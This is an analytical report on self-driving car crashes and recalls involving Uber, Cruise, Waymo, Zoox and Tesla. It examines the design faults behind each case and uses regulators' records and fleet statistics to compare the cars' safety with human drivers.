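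The pause, the all-or-nothing braking rule and the missing crossing goal are specification failures, since the software did what its designers had written. The discarded tracking history is a prediction fault. A higher weight on pedestrian harm would not have corrected it, because the software did not predict a collision until 1.5 seconds before impact. The unstable labels are a perception fault, and the NTSB's data do not establish why the labels kept changing.

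### The operator and the missing safeguards

Uber defended these rules by saying that the software was experimental and a human was there to handle emergencies. The NTSB accepts that a test system will have such limits and asks what compensated for them. The software did not warn the operator when the pause began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. She looked up about one second before impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than the SUV's video suggests, in which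 Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before the collision. They also found that nothing would have blocked the operator's view of Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

The NTSB lists Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. In autumn 2017, Uber went from two employees in each test vehicle to one, which let it run more vehicles. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Yet its managers checked cabin videos only occasionally, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of the operator in this crash. The NTSB also found that Herzberg contributed to the crash by crossing unlawfully and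 that drugs may have impaired her judgment.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's software switched it off. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system working, assuming perfect sensors. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

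After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake hard even when braking could only make an impact less severe. Uber also removed the one-second pause and reported no rise in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber's engineers already knew the scene, so the simulation shows that the faults could be fixed but is weaker evidence of how the software would have handled the next unusual pedestrian.

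### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash using both reports, a redacted technical one of 86 pages and a legal one of 109 pages.

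According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before that car hit her. Exponent attributed the second impact to the human-driven car, which had launched her in front of the robotaxi. Smart Cities Dive puts the speed of the second impact at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

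The robotaxi then stopped. If it had stayed there, its part in the crash would have been limited to a collision caused by a human driver. But it misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fortune (2024) reports that it dragged the woman 20 feet (6 metres) while she was pinned between its wheels, causing severe injuries. She survived. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that led the car to continue: it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

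Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But moving to the kerb also carries risk, and in this crash nearly all of it fell on a person the software had lost track of.

Suppose, using invented figures, that staying in the lane has an expected harm of 2 units, from rear-end collisions and blocked traffic, and that pulling over has an expected harm of 0.5 units if nobody is under the car. Dragging somebody adds 1,000 units. Pulling over is then the worse choice if the chance that somebody is under the car exceeds 1.5 / 1,000, or 0.15%. Just after a car has hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, the chance is far higher than that. A planner that counts only the people it currently detects treats the chance as zero and pulls over.

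Exponent's findings, as reported, are that the car misperceived the impact and that a correct reading would have led to an emergency stop. On that account, the main fault was in perception. It could also be called a specification failure, because the design let the car move off on the basis of one classification, without first accounting for a pedestrian it had been tracking seconds earlier. Her disappearance from the car's tracking was evidence about where she might be. A human driver who had seen someone thrown in front of the car and then felt a bump would get out and look.

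### What Cruise told the regulators

Fortune reports that Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and did not mention that it had dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company did not disclose the car's pull-over and the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

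A judge at California's utilities regulator ordered Cruise to attach the law firm's report to a proposed settlement, and the company later notified the regulator of the report's release (Cruise, 2024). Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The law firm's report does contain material that complicates the charge of concealment, including a record that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

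Many people know these findings only from news coverage. Luu read five news stories about the legal report, skimmed the report, and thought four of the five writers had probably not read it.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV.

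The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit the pedestrian near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell and had minor injuries, but got up and walked to the kerb. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the street, where it waited for the police. In this case the car did not move off until a person had looked at the situation.

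The NTSB has not published the speed at contact. Waymo says its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes the company as saying the 14 mph figure comes from its peer-reviewed model of human drivers.

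If the car and the human both brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the car braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. That is a plausible advantage for a computer over an attentive person. Peer review of the model does not settle whether the model's assumptions about this crash are right, such as when a driver would first have seen the girl. Even if Waymo's figure is right, the comparison takes the approach speed of 17 mph as given, and regulators are questioning that speed.

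In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, which had studied video from the school and the car, describes a queue of vehicles at a stop sign. In either case, a driver could have expected children to step out between the vehicles.

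### How much the approach speed mattered

Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers, so Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much slower its car needed to be. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6², or 253. A car that began braking at the same spot from any speed below √253, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped before reaching the girl. On the same basis, a human driver who needs one second to react, and who would have hit her at 14 mph after approaching at 17, would have avoided her by approaching at just under 14.

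This calculation depends on Waymo's unverified contact speed and assumes that the girl would have been in the same place relative to the car. A slower car would have reached the gap later, when she might have been in the middle of the lane or already across. The calculation still shows that a cautious human could have done better than the robotaxi, despite slower reactions. Five queuing vehicles take up perhaps 35 metres, so passing them at 14 mph instead of 17 would have added only about one second.

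It is less clear whether the car broke a speed limit. The impact happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that a car doing 17 mph there had probably been over the lower limit moments earlier. It may have been, but it could also have sped up after leaving the 15-mph zone. Going from 15 to 17 mph over 40 feet takes only gentle acceleration, about 0.5 m/s². The car began braking before the point of impact, so it had less than 40 feet and would have needed to accelerate somewhat harder. Its logged speed at the boundary would resolve the question.

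KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, who says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many humans do not. This is a fair point about typical drivers, but Waymo's comparison is with a careful driver, who would not speed past a school. Riggs would compare the robotaxi with the traffic it replaces, while NHTSA is comparing it with a driver who takes appropriate care near a school.

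The crash may not involve a specification failure, since a child can run out too suddenly for any car to stop. If Waymo's planner slows for gaps where children may be hidden and still chose 17 mph, the issue is how it weighed the risk to a child against a second's delay. If it reacts only to people it has detected, the risk to the hidden girl did not affect the car's speed until she appeared. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct. NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones, sets speeds in them and recognises groups of children, and what decisions led to the collision, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

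Both federal investigations appear to be open. NHTSA began its preliminary evaluation of an estimated 3,067 vehicles on 28 January 2026. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026, mentioned that evaluation but gave no outcome. The NTSB released its preliminary findings on 3 March 2026 but has not determined a probable cause. In September, its page still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation.

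### Limits of learning from individual crashes

A good case report can establish a mechanism. No statistics on Uber's fleet would have revealed that its software discarded a pedestrian's previous positions whenever it reclassified her. Before Herzberg's death, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with the software in control. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test vehicle, and none involved hitting a pedestrian. Uber's vehicles had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The flaw was presumably present on many of those trips, but nobody investigated it because it did no visible harm.

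For the same reason, a case report can't establish how often a fault occurs or whether a rule does more harm than good. In 25 of Uber's 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The pause before emergency braking may have prevented similar collisions. Investigators looked closely at the one crash in which the pause delayed necessary braking, but there is no comparable record of the times it prevented unnecessary braking.

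Investigators also choose cases partly by their severity and the attention they attract. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County by early October 2026. More than 80% caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was stationary in 82. The Santa Monica crash, in the same county and year, caused only minor injuries and would probably have drawn less scrutiny if the pedestrian had been an adult on an ordinary street. Because investigated cases are selected in this way, rates of pedestrian injury have to be calculated from data on whole fleets.

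Crashes that draw public attention are not always investigated. In late 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco killed a well-known neighbourhood cat called KitKat. According to the Los Angeles Times' January report on the Santa Monica crash, video shows the cat under the car for several seconds before the car pulled away, while a woman crouched beside it trying to coax the cat out. This resembles the second half of the Cruise crash, but without published logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the software had lost track of the cat, never detected it, or detected it and set off anyway.

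## Recalls and defect investigations over poles, gates, hard braking and school buses

Recall records cover many faults that injured nobody and that crash investigators would rarely examine. In the United States, a manufacturer issuing a safety recall reports the defect, the risk and the remedy to NHTSA. For driverless fleets the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed on every car before filing the report. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative, beginning with a preliminary evaluation, and can open a recall query to check whether a remedy worked.

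Manufacturers write the recall reports, so they decide how much to explain. Waymo gave no entry under "Description of the Cause" in its reports on poles, barriers, school buses and flooded roads. Readers have to infer the cause from the company's description of the defect.

### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. The crash damaged the car and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

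- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The damage score is a rare public sign of how a deployed system values objects. Waymo doesn't define it, but it is probably an estimate of the damage that hitting an object would cause. A car needs an estimate like this to tell a plastic bag from a boulder. The planner would use the score to measure harm when comparing possible paths.

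Suppose a path is certain to hit the pole, and finding another place to stop adds 2 units of delay. The planner stops elsewhere if the pole's damage score is 50, but with a score of 1 it drives into the pole, even if the designers chose the right weight for property. These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published its scores or how its planner uses them.

The report therefore points to a wrong estimate from perception and a gap in the map. It does not explain why the score was low or whose damage it measured. Hitting a pole at higher speeds can badly injure a car's occupants, so a low score could have put passengers at risk as well as property. The fourth condition may explain why the error went unnoticed, because a car that steers around a bin beside a pole also misses the pole.

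Waymo updated the software in all the affected vehicles by 3 June and had them all using a corrected map by 6 June. The Robot Report describes the software update as correcting the low damage score. Waymo told NHTSA only that the update improved the response to poles and similar permanent objects. The update might have raised the score or made the planner avoid such objects whatever their score.

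### Gates and chains

NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo eight days before the car hit the pole. The opening document, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes. Some cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, and others had apparently disobeyed traffic signals or signs. NHTSA wrote in a later letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2*, that several of the collisions were with clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

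Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers a recall of 1,212 vehicles and lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes the collisions either to how its system detected the barrier or to how it responded after detecting it. A thin chain may be hard to detect, and if the system misses it, the planner has nothing to avoid. If the system detects the chain but treats it as harmless, the fault resembles the one in the pole case. Waymo does not say how many collisions had each cause.

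Waymo released a software fix on 7 November 2024, and it reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions but gives no rate. The last collision it lists happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the report does not specify which version that car was running.

NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025. By then it had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to the CarComplaints article *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The agency cited the pole and barrier recalls in its decision, according to a Reuters report published by Voice of Nigeria as *US closes probe into Waymo self driving collisions*. The increase from 22 reports to 367 suggests that the number of incidents reported when an investigation opens is a poor guide to how common a problem is.

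### Hard braking and the rider behind

The cars that hit poles and barriers reacted too little to them. A car that brakes too readily shifts the risk to its occupants and anyone following.

Zoox (2025) describes two crashes in April 2024, both of test vehicles with safety drivers on board. In Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist to one side, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and moved across its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the back of the car.

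If a car brakes from 30 km/h at 7 m/s² and the rider behind it takes a second to react before braking equally hard, the rider needs a gap of about 8 metres if both were travelling at the same speed. If the rider had already accelerated to 40 km/h, the gap needed is about 15 metres. A planner that doesn't account for traffic behind the car would brake the same way in both cases.

The San Francisco crash appears to have involved a prediction error, because the software overestimated the chance of a collision. The Las Vegas crash is harder to classify. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the fault could occur when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk and the car's light had just turned green. Zoox described the reaction as overcautious. The software may have given too much weight to the cyclist's safety, lacked a term for traffic behind the car, or overestimated the chance that the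 cyclist would ride out.

Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences minor. It filed a recall in March 2025 anyway, citing the agency's position. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the company's vehicles contributed to four collisions by braking hard. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries.

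Tesla's "phantom braking" affected far more vehicles. Drivers of the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y complained that their cars slowed suddenly on clear roads while a driver-assistance feature was on. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the complaints typically described a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speeds. This could mean anything from gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² (10 mph over three seconds) to nearly an emergency stop (20 mph in one second).

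| | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 258 | 695,000 |
| Incidents counted by NHTSA | 4 | 25,900 |
| Collisions | 4 | 0 |
| People injured | 3 | 0 |
| Investigation | May 2024 to March 2025 | February 2022 to June 2026 |
| Outcome | Recall | Closed without a recall |

Some evidence in the Tesla case points to a perception fault. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data corresponded with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The agency did not establish a cause. It closed the case because the cars had stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

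Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking, which may explain much of the decline. But NHTSA observed that complaints rose when the problem was in the news, so fading publicity may also have contributed.

Differences in traffic probably explain much of why Zoox's hard braking led to collisions and Tesla's did not. The motorcyclists in the two Zoox crashes were close behind the car or closing on it in a city, whereas vehicles on a highway usually follow at a greater distance. The Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi. The absence of Tesla crashes is therefore weak evidence that a driverless car with the same fault would be safe.

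### Why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

State laws in the United States require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and to stay stopped while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. These laws protect children who are not yet in the road. A planner that counts only the people it detects might detect no one in the lane and assign no benefit to waiting.

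On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street while children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus near the children and down its other side, past the extended stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents.

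Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles, describes the mechanism. The software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the system sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path.

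These features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and the system then began to classify itself as blocking the buses.

A simple calculation shows how the two parts could interact. Suppose the penalty is 10 for blocking a priority vehicle and 3 for passing a stopped school bus. If the old prediction method gives a 10% chance that the car is in the way, waiting has an expected penalty of 1, so the car stays. If the new method gives 50%, the expected penalty rises to 5, so the car goes. The penalty for passing the bus is too low under both methods, but it leads the car to pass the bus only under the new one. Waymo doesn't disclose whether its system uses numerical weights here or a fixed order of priorities.

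The record therefore points to a specification failure, a wrong priority that a change in prediction exposed. Waymo's updated software no longer puts clearing the way for other vehicles above staying stopped for a school bus. This is a better fix than adjusting the predictions alone, because the car should wait even when its prediction is wrong.

Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault, and said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed the buses. That ability makes a collision less likely, but a child who runs out from behind a bus may leave the car too little time to stop, as in the Santa Monica crash. The Straits Times reported that in one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then set off while a student was crossing the street.

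### The remote worker's answer in Austin

Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 cases by late January. Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked the company not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.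 Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the Waymo moved.

The worker made the immediate error. The system had detected enough to stop, and there is no evidence in the NTSB's account that it moved off to avoid blocking the bus. But Waymo had designed the system so that one person's answer could let the car proceed.

Suppose the software had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that remote workers answer this question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

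(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

A planner that treats the answer as certain sets that chance to zero. The NTSB has not published the software's estimate or the workers' error rate, so it isn't clear whether the car should have asked again or waited. Waiting for the bus to leave would have done very little harm, since the car was empty.

Less than six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo what remote workers do around stopped school buses and what criteria they or the software use to decide that a car may proceed. It had also asked how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate.

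### Recall query RQ26006

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

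The update may have worked even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and roughly nine months of school passed between the end of the update and the opening of the query. If the fleet size and the rate of violations had stayed constant, about 80% of the incidents would have fallen in the later period. If only 51% did, the monthly rate would have dropped by about three quarters. But if NHTSA's count stopped in January 2026, even a bare majority would suggest little improvement.

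Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the total count as confidential, so outsiders can't make this comparison. The blog also found only eight citations from the Austin district in NHTSA's summary, while news reports gave 19 violations, and could not explain the difference.

The causes of the later incidents matter as much as their number, because an update that changes the car's priorities cannot prevent a violation that begins with a remote worker's wrong answer. If most of the later incidents began this way, the update may have worked as intended and still left children at much the same risk.

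### An allegation about Tesla's Robotaxis

A petition that NHTSA received on 23 September 2026 alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to video footage. On 9 October the agency began evaluating whether to grant the petition, which concerns an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA lists no crashes or injuries and has made no finding.

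If the allegation is true, the cause could be a missed sign, a map without the zone's hours, or a planner that weights progress or matching other traffic too heavily. Tesla's request to exceed detected speed limits in Europe concerns its supervised software, so it does not show how the Robotaxis behave near American schools.

### What a patch leaves untested

Software patches have an advantage over human learning because they can reach a whole fleet, whereas drivers learn almost nothing from one another's crashes. Sixteen days after a Waymo hit a pole in Phoenix, every affected car had new software and a new map. Zoox reported no further cases of either braking fault after April 2024. But a successful patch shows only that the system now handles the situations its developers tested.

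Waymo's vehicles continued to hit gates and chains after the pole update, until December 2024. The company has not disclosed which other objects receive low damage scores. The most serious error would be to mistake a person for debris and give them a low score. Nothing in the public record suggests that this has happened, but a test with poles would not rule it out.

A patch can also move risk from one person to another. If Zoox's software now brakes less readily for a cyclist near a crosswalk, the motorcyclist behind is safer, but the cyclist may be in more danger if she rides into the car's path. NHTSA closed the case partly on data showing that the hard-braking incidents had been resolved, but did not mention in its closing summary any test of whether the updated cars still brake in time when they need to.

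The school-bus fault appeared after Waymo changed a different part of its software, so a repair that works in one release may not work in the next. Developers would have to repeat the school-bus tests after every change to the prediction software, even one that seems unrelated to buses.

Correcting one priority leaves the others unchanged, as with the penalties in published rewards. Zoox recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (Zoox, 2025) attributes some of these cases to badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic, a problem that closely resembles Waymo's with the buses. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction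 Zones* quotes "prioritizing other hazards" as one explanation.

Sometimes a company restricts where its cars drive while it works on a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the fault as slowing without stopping. Since the car had detected the water, the fault seems to lie in its response, although Waymo doesn't say whether a weight or a fixed rule produced it. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This protects passengers only if Waymo anticipates the flood, because a car that reaches unexpected water may still drive in.

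## Crash and insurance statistics from driverless fleets

Investigations and recalls record faults, but they seldom show how driverless cars compare with human drivers over the same distance. Fleet statistics allow that comparison by giving crashes per mile. If driverless cars protected their passengers but hit more cyclists, these statistics could show it.

Nearly all the usable figures concern Waymo, which publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required operators to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but no national rule requires them to report mileage.

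### Waymo's injury crashes by type

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crash count with a benchmark, the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table covers crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault. Its last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of reductions reasonably compatible with so few crashes. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's rounded counts using a method explained below.

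| Crash type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–96% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 73–93% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–91% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 89–99% |

On these figures, every group of vulnerable road users is much safer around a Waymo than around an average driver. The three intervals overlap, so the table doesn't show that pedestrians gain more than motorcyclists. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% lower, at about 3 instead of 58, which is too few to break down by type of road user.

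Two peer-reviewed papers preceded these figures. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles, or three crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of that paper gives reductions of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The percentages have changed little since, although the newer totals include the older miles.

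### A pedestrian comparison worked by hand

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported human crashes in the same urban areas. They found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile overall and 81% fewer with injuries.

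Their pedestrian result is much less certain. In about 50 million miles, Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian that they judged serious enough for a police report. Human drivers had 18,723 such crashes in about 222 billion miles.

Waymo: 1 / 50 = 0.020 per million miles

Humans: 18,723 / 222,000 = 0.084 per million miles

Ratio: 0.020 / 0.084 = 0.24, or 76% fewer

A standard approximation gives the interval by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96/√n), where n is the number of Waymo crashes. The human count is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty. With n = 1, the factor is about 7.1 and the interval runs from 0.03 to about 1.7, so the true rate could be anywhere from 97% below the human rate to roughly 70% above it.

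Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, compared with 2.5 predicted from the human rate, which gives a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. This isn't evidence that Waymo endangers cyclists, but it doesn't confirm the large reduction in Waymo's own figures. The interval narrows slowly as crashes accumulate. Its upper end is 3.1 times the ratio with three crashes, 2.1 times with seven and 1.2 times with 100.

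### How many miles a test of deaths needs

Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in the IIHS sample, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes every 50 million miles. Waymo had none in that distance, but human drivers would also have none about a third of the time by chance.

If a driverless fleet's true fatal crash rate is half the human rate, the fleet would have to record about eight fatal crashes before the confidence interval excluded "no difference", because e^(1.96/√n) must be below 2, where n is the number of fatal crashes. That would take about 730 million miles. If the true reduction is only 20%, it would take 77 fatal crashes and about 4.4 billion miles. If pedestrian deaths made up a fifth of fatal crashes, detecting a halving in those alone would take about 3.6 billion miles.

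Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a separate statistical test of deaths. It points to its reconstruction of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a study can suggest a large benefit, but it does not cover new crashes that the software might cause.

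A death in a crash with a Waymo may be weak evidence of how well the Waymo was driving. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car struck him. Waymo's method counts the worst injury in the whole crash sequence, so it includes deaths like this whether or not the Waymo did anything wrong.

### Occupants and people in other cars

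Airbag deployments give a better idea of which vehicle an injured person was in than a count of injury crashes does. The Waymo's own airbags went off 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 for a human-driven car, a reduction of 95%. For airbags in any vehicle in the crash, the rates were 0.29 and 1.61. Subtracting the first rates from these leaves the crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags went off. Waymo had 0.24 of these per million miles and human drivers had 0.55, a reduction of only about 56%.

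By this measure, people in the ego vehicle gained more than people in other cars. This difference could arise without a planner that favors its passengers, because front airbags mostly go off in a car that runs into something, and a driver has more control over hitting another car than over being hit. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than humans did, while other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often. The interval for the second figure just includes no difference.

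Empty cars further complicate the injury figures. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that the IIHS study counted. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much this affects injury rates across operators. In one comparison, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap. The adjustment is approximate because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

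Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the overall reduction in injuries isn't just due to cars driving empty. Empty cars hardly affect the comparison for pedestrians and cyclists, since an empty car can injure them just as badly.

Police reports are a poor record of property damage. The IIHS study counted one reportable Waymo crash with a fixed object, compared with 6.5 expected at the human rate, though the uncertainty interval still includes no difference. Waymo's recall over gates and chains listed 16 collisions from nearly the same years, so the study's count can include few, if any, of them.

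### Insurance claims for injury and property damage

Insurers record property damage and injuries separately. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims, in which other people ask the insured party to pay for harm it allegedly caused. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Insurance Journal (2023) reports 76% fewer property-damage claims than the human baseline and no bodily-injury claims. The baseline, adjusted by ZIP code, came from more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles.

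Although the fleet recorded no injury claims, its true rate could have been as high as 0.8 per million miles, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number of events is about three when none are observed.

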